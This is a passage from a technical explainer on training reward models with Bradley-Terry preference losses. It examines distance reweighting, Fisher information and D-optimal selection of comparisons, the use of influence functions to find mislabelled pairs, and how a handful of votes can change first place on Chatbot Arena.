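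The explanation for why the penalty works is less convincing than the results. Hong and colleagues write that it pushes back on each response in proportion to that response's own score, which would restrain outliers. But the derivative of the penalty they define is proportional to the batch average and is the same for every response. A batch with scores of 20 and −20 averages zero, so it incurs no penalty. Because the penalty pushes the chosen and rejected scores equally, it can affect the distance between them only indirectly. The lengths of the representations did vary less in models trained with the penalty, but the reason remains unclear.

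Results from other groups are less favourable. When Xie and colleagues added the penalty when training Gemma on Unified-Feedback, the average RewardBench score stayed the same and the Reasoning score fell by a point, to 74.40. *BaseReward* (2025), a paper on reward models for images and text, tested a related penalty that keeps scores centred on zero but left it out of its default training.

### Is the effect of distance a bias?

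Xie and colleagues treat the effect of distance as a distortion because they want the size of an update to reflect how wrong the model is. Distance is a poor measure of preference strength. The two answers about sleeping better are probably far apart in the network's representation, even though judges would disagree about which to prefer. The two programs are close together, even though one is clearly better.

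The standard loss gives a distant pair a larger gradient because the same parameter change affects its reward gap more, not because it treats distance as a measure of preference strength. Such a pair can also carry more information about the parameters. With fixed features and enough training, the larger gradient needn't bias the result. The average update from a pair is proportional to (q − p)x, where q is the judges' preference probability, p is the model's prediction, and x is the difference between the two responses' features. NormBT multiplies this update by μ/‖x‖. If the model can match the judges' preferences on every pair, q − p is zero everywhere at the solution, and both losses lead to the same parameters.

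Reward models usually train for one or two epochs, so pairs whose reward gaps grow slowly may still be misranked when training stops. A model that can't match every preference also has to compromise between pairs, and the weight each pair gets in training determines which ones it fits poorly. In both cases the standard loss favours pairs whose responses are far apart in the model's representation space. Correcting for this distance can help if the close pairs contain distinctions that matter.

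Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some close pairs are near-duplicates with little or no real difference in quality, and that NormBT could amplify their noise. If judges are evenly split on a pair at distance 1, the standard deviation of its push in the final layer is 0.5 under the standard loss, but 2.5 under NormBT with μ = 5. Their training data excluded pairs with identical ratings, which removed many such cases, so NormBT might perform worse on a dataset without this filter.

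Paraphrases are an extreme case, because the right score gap between two texts with the same meaning is close to zero. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on inputs reworded without changing the meaning or the correct ranking, and finds that leading models become substantially less accurate. Training them to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved that loss on Chat-Hard. A reward model thus needs to separate some texts that look nearly alike and ignore the differences between others, and distance alone doesn't determine which is correct.

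Removing the effect of distance from the scores themselves also hurts performance. Hong and colleagues tested a loss that divides the reward gap by √(r_chosen² + r_rejected²), and it performed worse than the standard loss in every test. They conclude that the length of a representation is useful for predicting rewards. But the division also caps the gap at √2, so the model can never assign more than about 80% probability to a recorded choice, which may explain the poor result. NormBT changes only the weight of each pair and does not limit how large the scores can grow.

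Reweighting also leaves the direction of each update unchanged, so if the chosen responses are both correct and much shorter, the model still learns to reward brevity along with correctness. *BiasReducer* (2026) addresses this problem after training, by editing the reward model's final-layer weights to reduce its biases for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

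## Which comparisons carry the most information about the parameters?

Statisticians use Fisher information to measure how precisely a set of comparisons determines the parameters once fitting is complete. For the Bradley-Terry model, it is the curvature of the loss. It differs from error weight and distance, which determine how far one comparison moves the parameters in one training step.

Near its minimum, the loss is shaped like a bowl. If the bowl is steep, a small change in the parameters makes the recorded choices much less probable, so only a narrow range of values fits the data well. If the bowl is shallow, very different values fit almost equally well.

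Take a single comparison, let x be response A's features minus B's, and let p = σ(w·x) be the probability that A wins. Let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score gap w·x is p − y. Differentiating again removes y, because it is a constant, and leaves the slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p). Each derivative with respect to the weights w also brings in a factor of x, so the curvature is the matrix

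p(1 − p) x xᵀ.

The product xxᵀ has a row and a column for each feature, and each entry is the product of two entries of x. For the earlier pair with x = (1, −2) and a gap of 1, p(1 − p) is 0.197. Multiplying xxᵀ by this gives 0.197 units of information about the weight on correctness and 0.79 about the weight on length. The off-diagonal entry of −0.39 means that the comparison constrains the two weights jointly, since we can't tell from one verdict which feature decided it.

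This formula does not include the recorded winner, so a researcher with an estimate of p can calculate a comparison's information before anyone judges it. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) derive the same matrix in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* and point out that the second derivative does not depend on the outcome.

If the model's probabilities are correct, a comparison's Fisher information is also the average squared gradient from its verdict. A win by A contributes p(1 − p)² and a win by B contributes (1 − p)p², for a total of p(1 − p), which is multiplied by xxᵀ. The same quantity measures the gradient noise at the end of training, so the pairs that make the last steps noisy also constrain the parameters most.

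Information from independent comparisons adds up. With enough data, the inverse of the total information matrix approximates the covariance of the fitted weights. For a single parameter, the standard error is therefore about one divided by the square root of the total information.

### The grandmaster and the novice

When each chess player has a separate rating, x contains only a 1, a −1 and zeros, so its length is always √2 and only p(1 − p) varies between games. It is highest, at 0.25, in an even match. In a game between the grandmaster and a novice rated four points lower, it is 0.018, about a fourteenth of that.

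Estimating the gap between two evenly matched players with a standard error of 0.5 takes 16 games. For the grandmaster and the novice, it takes about 226, of which the novice would win about four. Those few upsets provide nearly all the information. An upset has only a 2% chance of happening, but upsets account for 98% of the average squared push. *Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025), a paper on choosing comparisons for reward models, uses the example of a world champion playing a newcomer to argue that a match with an obvious winner reveals little about either player.

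### Why near-ties lose their advantage in a reward model

The chess argument depends on x having a fixed length. In a reward model with features, the gap is w·x, where x is the difference between the two responses' features. When the gap is small, it is often because the two responses are nearly the same. The verdict on such a pair is unpredictable, but x is short.

Suppose the responses differ along a single feature, by an amount s, and the weight on that feature is θ. The gap is d = θs, and the information about θ is

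s²p(1 − p) = d²p(1 − p) / θ².

The factor d² grows with the gap while p(1 − p) shrinks. Their product peaks when d(2p − 1) = 2, at a gap of about 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. The table shows the values for θ = 1 and the number of comparisons needed to estimate θ with a standard error of 0.1.

| Gap | Win rate | Information about the gap, p(1 − p) | Information about θ | Comparisons needed |
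|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 0.25 | 0.0099 | 10,100 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 509 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.076 | 0.44 | 228 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.0066 | 0.17 | 602 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 0.0045 | 22,000 |

Compared with a pair on which 55% of judges agree, a pair with 92% agreement carries 44 times as much information about θ, and one with 99.3% agreement carries 17 times as much. The information stays above half its maximum for win rates between about 75% and 99%. It falls back to its value at 55% agreement (a gap of 0.2) only when the gap reaches about 9, where the weaker response wins roughly once in 8,000 comparisons.

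To see why, suppose θ were really 2 instead of 1. The win rate for the near-tie would rise from 55% to 60%, which would take hundreds of verdicts to detect. For the pair at 2.4, it would rise from 92% to 99%, so the share of upsets would fall from one in twelve to less than one in a hundred. For the pair at 10, upsets are already so rare that nobody would notice the drop.

The same peak appears in chess when a large rating gap is measured through a chain of games. Measuring the four-point gap between the grandmaster and the novice directly takes 226 games. If both instead play someone rated halfway between them, the same precision takes 152 games in total. With three intermediate players, each a point apart, the total rises to 326, because each extra link adds its own error. The best chain has links as close as possible to 2.4 points.

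### Two kinds of near-tie

Responses can also tie because their differences cancel out. In the earlier reward model, with a weight of 2 on correctness and 0.5 on each hundred words of length, a correct answer that is 400 words shorter than a wrong one has x = (1, −4) and a gap of zero. The two answers are very different, and each verdict carries a lot of information about how many extra words are worth one correct answer. The two answers about sleeping better may also be such a pair, with one's brevity offsetting the other's detail.

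Exact ties can establish the ratio between the weights but not their overall scale, which determines how confident the model is about other pairs. If every pair in a dataset has w·x = 0, doubling all the weights leaves every gap at zero and every prediction at 50%. Estimating the scale requires pairs with clearer winners.

A set of comparisons therefore needs variety, and the best comparison to add depends on what the set already contains. Statisticians have several ways to reduce the information matrix to a single number to maximise. D-optimal design uses the determinant. A larger determinant means a smaller volume of plausible parameter values, and the determinant is zero if the comparisons leave any combination of weights completely undetermined.

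Two simpler rules consider each pair separately. Entropy sampling, also called uncertainty sampling, picks the pairs whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Maximum-difference selection does the opposite and picks the pairs with the largest predicted gaps.

Suppose a developer can label only two pairs from a pool of five. Two pairs in the pool are copies of the tie above, with x = (1, −4). A third has x = (1, 0) and a gap of 2, and the last two have x = (1, 4) and x = (1, 5), with gaps of 4 and 4.5.

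| Rule | Pairs chosen | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy sampling | both ties | 0 |
| Maximum difference | gaps of 4 and 4.5 | 0.0002 |
| D-optimal design | one tie and the gap of 2 | 0.42 |

The comparisons chosen by entropy sampling provide information about the trade-off between the features but none about the scale. Maximum difference selects two pairs that differ in nearly the same way and whose outcomes the model can already predict. D-optimal design selects one tied pair and one with a moderately clear winner.

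The determinant is also useful because rescaling a feature doesn't change which pairs D-optimal design picks. If a network stores one feature as numbers ten times as large, the determinant of every candidate set grows by the same factor. The representation distance doesn't have this property.

### Tests on reward models

Shen and colleagues compared eight rules for choosing which pairs to label. They used prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets and responses from three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B). In each round, they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, giving 22,500 possible pairs of responses to the same prompt. Each rule chose between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs, and an existing reward model labeled them in place of people. The researchers then retrained their own model on all the labels so far.

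The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers that took a language model's numerical description of each prompt and response as input. Shen and colleagues calculated information only for its final layer, treating the features from the earlier layers as fixed. There were still far too many possible batches to check each one, so they estimated how much a small change in each pair's weight would change the determinant and took the pairs with the largest effect. For D-optimal design, this amounts to ranking pairs by p(1 − p) xᵀM⁻¹x, where M is the information matrix of the whole pool. A pair scores highly if its verdict is uncertain and its x points in a direction that few other pairs cover.

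Two versions of D-optimal design, one of which also counted the information in earlier labels, outperformed the other rules, which included entropy sampling, maximum difference and a determinant that ignored p. With either version, the trained model ranked 500 responses to each test prompt more accurately, picked better responses from among them, and varied less between five repetitions. The paper shows these results as learning curves and gives no single figure for the size of the advantage. Existing reward models supplied both the labels and the test scores, so the experiment measures how quickly one model learns to imitate another, not how well it predicts human judgments.

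Entropy sampling improved most when the researchers allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts. A likely reason is that two responses with similar scores differ more when they answer different questions, so x is longer and the near-tie carries more information. These comparisons require people to judge whether a good answer about tax is better than a good poem, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that people may not be able to do this.

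Entropy sampling does much better in rankings without features, as the formula predicts. Jayasinghe and colleagues simulated the ranking of 5 to 25 pieces of schoolwork, each with its own score. They tested six rules, not including D-optimal design, and entropy sampling recovered the order most accurately when noise in the judgments was low or moderate.

At the highest noise level, a one-step lookahead rule did better than entropy sampling. It picks the pair whose verdict should most increase the spread of the estimated scores relative to their uncertainty. In one setting, with ten items and 100 comparisons, the median share of pairs in the wrong order was 7% with this rule and 9% with entropy sampling. Entropy sampling still gave a better estimate of how uncertain each item's rank was. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that in very noisy data, entropy sampling repeatedly selects pairs whose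 verdicts are unreliable.

### Generating informative pairs

The choice of pairs can begin earlier, when the language model writes the responses. Feng and colleagues derive an information matrix for DPO that again has the form p(1 − p)xxᵀ, where p(1 − p) is the variance of the label and x is now the difference between two gradients. They write that feedback is most informative when the responses are of similar quality, and that the gradients should also differ greatly. Similar quality makes a pair more informative only if the gradient difference stays fixed. If the responses become more alike as their scores approach each other, xxᵀ can shrink faster than p(1 − p) grows.

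Their method, PILAF, draws both responses from the current model half the time. Otherwise, it draws one response from a version of the model that exaggerates the changes from training so far and the other from a version that partly reverses them, which tends to widen the reward gap between the two responses. The researchers prove that an idealised form of the method concentrates information on the parameter directions that most affect the trained model's expected reward.

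In the experiments, a Llama 3.1 8B model learned from the preferences of an existing reward model. The table shows the final reward minus a penalty for how far the model moved from its starting point, so less negative numbers are better. The program collected a large set of labels before each round of training in the iterative setting, and new labels at every step in the online setting.

| Source of the two responses | Iterative | Online |
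|---|---|---|
| Both from the current model | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Highest and lowest of eight by the model's own estimate | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| One from the current model, one from the starting model | −12.80 | −8.96 |
| PILAF | −12.30 | −6.42 |

In the iterative setting, PILAF reached the other methods' final reward with about 40% less training, although generating its responses takes 50% more compute than ordinary sampling. Picking the highest and lowest of eight responses, which resembles maximum-difference selection, beat ordinary sampling but not PILAF. This fits the idea that moderate gaps are more useful than typical or extreme ones. It is weak evidence that usefulness peaks at any particular gap, because the methods also differ in which responses they produce, and the third method also uses a different loss.

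PILAF changes how the model generates responses and never calculates a determinant. However, a 2025 review, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, groups it with the work of Shen and colleagues as methods that choose pairs by maximising the determinant of the information matrix, which is D-optimal design.

### When only the order matters

A larger determinant means more precise weights, but a developer may only need the model to rank each pair correctly. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties deserve more labels in that case. Suppose the data put one pair's reward gap at 3, give or take 2, and another's at 0.2, give or take 0.5. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range is positive, while the second gap could still be negative. Their rule subtracts the size of each estimated gap from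 its margin of error and labels the pair with the largest result. The results here are −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the rule labels the second.

They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are a hundred pairs, each depending on its own feature. The gap is 1 for 99 of them and 0.1 for the last. A rule that only equalises precision keeps labelling all the pairs until the order of the last one is clear, which takes on the order of 100/0.1², or 10,000, labels. The new rule stops labelling the easy pairs once their order is clear, so it needs on the order of 100 + 1/0.1², or 200. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

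The result is consistent with the peak at 2.4. Near-ties should get more labels here because each label on them provides so little information. In the proof, the number of labels needed to determine a pair's order is proportional to 1/(d²p(1 − p)), the inverse of the information about θ when θ = 1. By this formula, a pair with a gap of 0.2 needs 44 times as many labels as one with a gap of 2.4.

Zhao and Jun tested the rule on Anthropic's preference data, training only a final layer on fixed features from a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. Over 50 repetitions, the rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five alternatives. D-optimal design did well early but then slowed, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and eventually caught up with the new rule. Zhao and Jun attribute the slowdown to D-optimal design ignoring the labels it collects, but their formula for it does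 use the labels, through the current estimate of p. A simpler explanation is that D-optimal design keeps refining weights after the order of most pairs is clear.

Uncertainty sampling can also fail badly. In a simulation by Zhao and Jun with 100 pairs and 15 features, 60 easy pairs differed in many directions, while 40 hard pairs had small gaps and shared one additional direction. The hard pairs' feature differences were also only 0.15 times as long. Measured by the sum of the information matrix's diagonal, a label on a typical easy pair carried about 38 times as much information as one on a hard pair. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the hard pairs and learned little about the other directions. Even after 20,000 labels, it could confidently order far fewer pairs than any other rule tested. The data were artificial, so the result doesn't show how often real datasets look like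 this.

### Information depends on the model being right

Fisher information is an average over the verdicts that the model expects. It helps developers decide which pairs to label next, but it doesn't measure the effect of a label already recorded, such as a rare win by the novice. It is therefore a poor guide to which labelled pairs to keep or discard.

The average also uses the model's own estimate of p. If 98% of judges would prefer A but the model gives A a 2% chance, p(1 − p) is 0.02, the same as if the model had correctly given A a 98% chance. A rule that relies on this number would skip this pair, even though its label could correct the mistake. At the start of training, when the model scores every pair as a tie, p(1 − p) is 0.25 for every pair, so D-optimal design selects pairs by their features alone.

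Calculations for the final layer also understate differences that the features below it represent poorly. The correct and faulty programs are a distance of 1 apart, compared with 10 for the refusal and the harmful answer. If both pairs are tied, the programs carry a hundredth as much information by this measure, so D-optimal design would rarely select them. Yet the lower layers may need such pairs to learn to represent the difference. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on features that already capture what matters to judges.

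## What would change if one comparison were removed or reversed?

The direct way to measure a comparison's influence is to remove the comparison or reverse its label, refit the model and see how it changes. Doing this for each of 80,000 pairs would take 80,000 extra training runs, so researchers usually estimate influence from a single fit.

The estimate relies on the gradients of all the pairs summing to zero at the best-fitting parameters. Removing one pair leaves the sum off by that pair's gradient, and the parameters then move until the remaining gradients sum to zero again. They move further in directions where the loss curves less, because the same move there changes the remaining gradients less.

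Let H be the curvature of the total loss, which in a linear model is the sum of p(1 − p)xxᵀ over all pairs. To a first approximation, including a pair shifts the fitted weights by

H⁻¹ (1 − σ(d)) x,

and removing it reverses this shift. Statisticians call this product of inverse curvature and gradient an influence function. Reversing the label changes the push by exactly x, so it shifts the weights by about H⁻¹x, however large the reward gap.

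A comparison with a small gradient can still have a large influence. A clear pair that the model ranks correctly has a small error weight, and so a small gradient, but it also adds little curvature. If the other pairs that bear on the same feature are just as clear, the total curvature in that direction is also small, and dividing the gradient by it can give a large influence.

### A hundred verdicts on one pair

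Suppose a hundred judges compare the same two responses, and no other data affect the gap between their fitted rewards. That gap is then the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses, so the exact effect of changing one verdict is easy to calculate.

| Wins to losses | Fitted gap | Remove a win | Turn a win into a loss | Remove a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 50 | 0 | −0.02 | −0.04 | +0.02 |
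| 75 to 25 | 1.10 | −0.01 | −0.05 | +0.04 |
| 90 to 10 | 2.20 | −0.01 | −0.11 | +0.11 |
| 99 to 1 | 4.60 | −0.01 | −0.70 | infinite |

At 99 to 1, a win has an error weight of 0.01, a fiftieth of its weight at 50 to 50. But the curvature, 100p(1 − p), also falls, from 25 to 0.99, so removing a win still moves the gap about half as much as it does for the evenly split pair. In general, removing a win changes the gap by about one divided by the number of wins, which only rises from 50 to 99 between the two splits.

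Turning a win into a loss changes the gap for the clear pair (99 to 1) by 0.70, about 18 times as much as at 50 to 50, because it doubles the number of losses. Removing the only loss, the most influential verdict in the table, makes the gap infinite because no verdict is left to limit it. The influence formula predicts a change of only 1.0 because it wrongly assumes that the curvature stays the same after the removal.

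How the clear and even pairs compare also depends on what we measure. Removing a win lowers the predicted win rate from 99% to 98.99% for the clear pair and from 50% to 49.5% for the even one, so it changes the clear pair's win rate a fiftieth as much. If only the order of the two responses matters, removing one win reverses the order in the even pair, while the clear pair would have to lose nearly all its wins.

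### When other pairs inform the same parameter

In a reward model, a clear pair usually shares its parameters with many other pairs. Suppose a model has one feature with weight θ, and developers fit it on 1,000 comparisons with a feature difference of x = 1. The better response wins 731 of them, so θ is 1 and the total curvature is 197. If the developers add one more comparison with a feature difference of 6, its reward gap is 6 and the model gives the better response a 99.75% chance of winning.

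| Added comparison | Push on θ | Change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Better response wins, x = 1 | 0.27 | +0.0014 |
| Better response wins, x = 6 | 0.015 | +0.00008 |
| Weaker response wins, x = 1 | −0.73 | −0.0037 |
| Weaker response wins, x = 6 | −5.99 | −0.030 |

In this example, removing a clear win (x = 6) changes θ less than removing an ordinary one (x = 1), but reversing it changes θ more. The clear win has about an eighteenth of the ordinary win's influence, because the other thousand comparisons supply nearly all the curvature. An upset at x = 6 changes θ 22 times as much as the ordinary win and 400 times as much as the clear win. Reversing the clear win lowers θ by 0.031, six times as much as reversing the ordinary win.

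The clear wins in both examples have tiny error weights, but they differ in leverage. A pair's leverage is the share of the curvature in its own direction that the pair itself supplies:

h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x.

Each of the hundred judgments on the isolated pair contributes a hundredth of the curvature, so each has a leverage of 0.01 whether the judgments split 50 to 50 or 99 to 1. The comparison at x = 6 has a leverage of only 0.00045.

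If the model assigns probability p to the recorded choice, the pair's effect on its own reward gap is about h/p, where h is the pair's leverage. When the model ranks the pair correctly, p is between 0.5 and 1, so the effect is between h and 2h. For an upset, p is close to zero and the effect is many times h. A clear, correctly ranked pair therefore has little effect on its own gap only if other pairs already determine that gap.

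Comparisons have high leverage where data are sparse. If two chess clubs have met in only two games, both between the same two players, each of those games has a leverage of 0.5, no matter how many games members play within their own clubs.

Something similar could happen in a reward model. Suppose one feature represents refusing a rare kind of dangerous request. The responses differ on this feature in 110 pairs, and the refusal wins 108 of them. Another feature represents bulleted lists. The responses differ on it in 10,000 pairs, and the one with the list wins 6,000. Each of these differences is 1. A refusal win has an error weight of 0.018, about 1/22 of the 0.4 for a list win. But removing one refusal win changes the weight on the refusal feature by 0.009, about 56 times the 0.00017 change in the list feature's weight when one list win is removed.

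Real refusals may be less isolated than this. If a network represents refusals of many different requests in much the same way, thousands of other pairs help determine the same weight, so removing one clear win has little effect.

### Two votes that change first place

Chatbot Arena, like Compar:IA, ranks language models by a Bradley-Terry fit to people's votes. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the leader. Their program estimated each vote's influence on the score gap between two models near the top, removed the votes that did most to keep the higher one ahead, and refitted the ranking. The influence formula is approximate, but every change the program reports appears in the refitted ranking.

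| Comparisons | Judge | Removals that change first place | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | people | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Chatbot Arena | language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| NBA basketball | game results | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Webdev Arena (web design) | people | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena (answers with web search) | people | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
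| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | language model | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-bench (80 prepared questions) | people | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

Both decisive votes on Chatbot Arena were upsets in which a version of GPT-4 lost, once to Vicuna-13b and once to StripedHyena-Nous-7b. The paper ranks these models 43rd and 45th, although an appendix places Vicuna 22nd. The paper is also inconsistent about which of the two leading GPT-4 versions lost. Its vote records list GPT-4-0125-preview. If the records are correct, removing the two votes moved that version from second place to first.

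In one of these two pairs, the user wanted to make Python classes installable with the tool pip, and in the other, the user wanted ideas for challenging C++ projects. The researchers asked GPT-5.1 to rate how different the answers in each pair were, on a scale where 5 means that one is clearly better. It gave the pairs 4.5 and 5 and favoured the GPT-4 answer both times. One language model's opinion can't establish that the voters were wrong, but it suggests that the answers differed clearly in quality and that the voters picked an unexpected winner.

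Other decisive votes came from close matches. One vote, a win by tenth-placed Gemini Pro over eleventh-placed Mixtral 8x7B, was enough to change the top ten. A match between two neighbours in the ranking moves both their scores, each with an error weight of about 0.5. An upset between one of them and a third model has an error weight near 1 but moves only one of the two neighbours' scores. If the neighbours have played equally often, both kinds of match change the gap between them by about the same amount.

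This may also explain why upsets decided first place. GPT-4-1106-preview had played more games than any other model, so each game moved its score less. A game between the two leaders would therefore have changed their gap less than an upset loss by the other version.

None of these votes changes a score by much, but they change the order because the models are almost tied. When Huang and colleagues excluded all games involving the second-placed model, it took 38 removals to displace the leader. When they excluded all games involving the second- to fifth-placed models, it took 63. They attribute the stability of MT-bench to its expert annotators and carefully designed questions, but a wider lead for its top model could also explain it.

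Most votes have little effect on which model ranks first. Huang and colleagues deleted a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, about 575, in each of 100 trials, and the same model stayed first in 77 of them. On the other datasets, the leader never changed. But the top rank can still be fragile. Even when they ranked models with overlapping confidence intervals as tied, removing 29 votes was enough to change the group in first place.

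The influence formula in the paper contains an extra factor of p(1 − p), which would make upsets seem less influential than they are. The program selected two upsets anyway, so the factor may be a misprint. If the program did use it, the search might have missed even smaller sets.

These numbers don't apply directly to neural reward models, where thousands of similar pairs affect the same parameters and may outweigh any single pair.

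### Influence in trained reward models

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested influence estimates on a reward model built from Llama 3 8B. They took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and reversed 6.56% of the labels so that the longer response won. After training, they estimated how much each training pair raised the loss on 2,629 validation pairs in which people had preferred the shorter response. They treated an increase in this loss as a sign that the training pair's label had been reversed.

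Given a random reversed pair and a random untouched pair, the influence score identified the reversed one 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ranking pairs by the model's lack of confidence in the recorded choice, which is the same as ranking them by error weight, succeeded 62% of the time. In a similar experiment where the researchers reversed labels to favour sycophantic responses, the figures were 71% for influence and 59% for error weight.

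Error weight was thus a poor guide to which labels were wrong, possibly because the model had trained for four epochs, long enough to learn some of the reversed labels. Once the model has learned a wrong label, that label's error weight is small.

However, the influence scores had an advantage in this test because they drew on validation pairs chosen to favour short responses, and the ranking by error weight did not. When the influence scores drew instead on pairs in which people had preferred the longer response, their success rate fell to 20%, far worse than guessing. The scores may therefore have mostly detected long chosen responses. All the reversed labels favoured the longer response by design, and the paper doesn't test a simple rule that flags such pairs.

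The method also found suspicious labels in the original data. Four annotators, two of them authors, reviewed the 100 pairs with the most harmful influence on the concise validation set, without seeing the recorded labels. They preferred the response labeled as rejected in 47 of these pairs, compared with 13 of 100 random pairs.

The researchers also reversed the labels of the most harmful pairs and retrained the model. In the sycophancy experiment, they reversed about 940 labels (6.26%). Accuracy rose from 56% to 72% on 171 pairs in which people had preferred the less sycophantic response, and fell from 74% to 68% on 150 pairs in which they had preferred the more sycophantic one. Some of the gain may be overfitting, because the researchers used the same 171 pairs to choose which labels to reverse.

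The corresponding results for length are hard to interpret. The reported accuracies, combined over short and long responses, imply that even the model trained on the original labels ranked only 49% of the validation pairs correctly. Either the published figures contain an error or the reward model had learned almost nothing useful about these pairs.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), in *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, tested removing pairs but not reversing them. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, leaving out the original texts to save computation. They then estimated each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs, removed those they estimated to be most harmful, and retrained from the same starting point. Removing 10% of the pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs.

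Gradient similarity compares a pair's gradient directly with the validation gradient and, unlike the influence function, ignores curvature. Removing the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity rated most helpful left the model no better than guessing. Removing the 30% that the influence function rated most helpful left accuracy at about 56%. Gradient similarity was therefore better at finding useful pairs.

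The results for harmful pairs are harder to reconcile. The two measures largely agreed on which pairs were worst, but removing the pairs that gradient similarity ranked worst worked no better than removing random ones. The authors speculate that curvature matters more around harmful examples. But the dataset was small, it was the only one tested, and the differences were a point or two, so noise could explain this result just as well.

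### Did the most influential pairs have large reward gaps?

Neither study reports the reward gaps of its most influential pairs, though Min and colleagues describe a "significant quality difference" between the responses in the harmful pairs they found. In the length experiment, the chosen response often contained factual errors while the rejected one was more accurate. This suggests that these pairs had high preference strength and wrong labels, but the trained model's reward gap could still have been any size and had either sign.

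Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, compared influence with the gap, but for DPO, where the gap comes from the language model's own probabilities. They trained Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 pairs and measured each pair's influence on 3,000 validation pairs. The correlation between gap and influence was 0.67.

Influence in this study is signed, and a positive value means that training on the pair should lower the validation loss. The correlation therefore means that pairs with larger gaps tended to have more positive influence, but not necessarily a larger effect. If a pair with a gap of −2 has an influence of −5 and a pair with a gap of 2 has an influence of +1, the correlation is positive even though the misranked pair has the larger effect.

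The researchers then split the training pairs into three equal groups by influence, continued training on each group separately, and tracked the loss on 300 test pairs. The loss rose with the lowest-influence group and fell steadily only with the middle group. With the highest-influence group, it fell and then rose again, although the average gap kept growing. The researchers attribute this to the model widening a few gaps a lot while many others shrank.

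Zhang and colleagues conclude that pairs with moderate influence are the most valuable, because the validation labels reflect people's preferences imperfectly. The method could also explain part of the result, since influence functions estimate the effect of a small change near the current parameters, while prolonged training on a third of the data is a large change. The early fall in loss for the highest-influence group is consistent with this explanation.

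They also find that the same pair can help one model and harm another. This follows from the formula because the error weight, the feature difference and the curvature all depend on the model.

### How approximations can hide clear pairs

Computing the exact curvature of a large network is impractical, so all three studies of trained models approximate it. Zhang and colleagues replace H with the identity matrix, which assumes that the loss curves equally in every direction. The estimated influence is then the error weight times a measure of how well the pair's gradient matches the validation gradient. Saturated pairs therefore score near zero unless their gradients are unusually large.

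Replacing the Hessian with the identity matrix can greatly understate the influence of clear pairs. If two responses are compared a hundred times, one win in a 99-to-1 split has half the influence of one win in a 50-to-50 split. With the identity matrix, the estimate would be a fiftieth.

Fein and Aranguiz-Dias estimate the curvature from the data but add 0.01 in every direction to keep the calculation stable. This damping can also hide the influence of clear pairs. In the example with refusals and lists, the average curvature per pair is 0.24 for the list feature and 0.0002 for the refusal feature. Adding 0.01 barely changes the list value but makes the refusal value about fifty times as large.

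| Curvature used in the estimate | Influence of a refusal's win compared with a list's win |
|---|---|
| Exact | 56 times as large |
| Exact plus 0.01 | 1.1 times as large |
| Identity matrix | 0.05 times as large |

Gradients in a real network have a different scale, so damping of 0.01 may matter more or less there, but the direction of the error is the same. Damping reduces estimated influence most where the data provide the least curvature, such as for a rare feature that only clear comparisons inform.

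Min and colleagues approximate the inverse curvature from the gradients of individual training pairs, and compress each gradient from 42 million numbers to about 65,000. The error of the underlying approximation could grow with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, though they point out that this is a worst case and that nobody can calculate exact influence for a model this size to check the actual error. Their evidence that the scores work is that the scores help find wrong labels, which doesn't test whether they are accurate for clear pairs with correct labels.

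The formula also assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. Reward model training often stops earlier, and a deep network's loss has many minima. Removing a pair can also change every later training step. Two runs that differ only in data order usually end with different parameters, and this difference may well be larger than the effect of removing one pair among thousands. Retraining experiments therefore usually remove or reverse whole groups of pairs.

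The influence of a group of comparisons can differ from the sum of its members' influences. If one response has 98 wins and 2 losses against another, removing one loss widens the gap between their fitted scores by only 0.69, because the other loss keeps the gap finite. Removing both makes it infinite. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their search can miss influential groups for this reason, so fewer than 92 removals might change first place on MT-bench.

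## Do clear comparisons stop mattering once the model ranks them correctly?

Once a model ranks a pair correctly with a large reward gap, more training on that pair changes the model very little. The error weight is 0.0025 at a gap of 6 and 0.000006 at a gap of 12. A pair whose error weight is this close to zero is saturated. So only pairs with small gaps seem to matter late in training. There is a proof of almost exactly this for linear models and one kind of dataset.

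### Data without contradictions

A set of comparisons is separable if some setting of the parameters ranks every pair correctly. In a linear model, this means some weight vector w gives a positive gap w·x for every pair. Doubling w doubles all the gaps and lowers the loss on every pair. Repeated doubling brings the total loss ever closer to zero without reaching it, so no finite weights minimise it.

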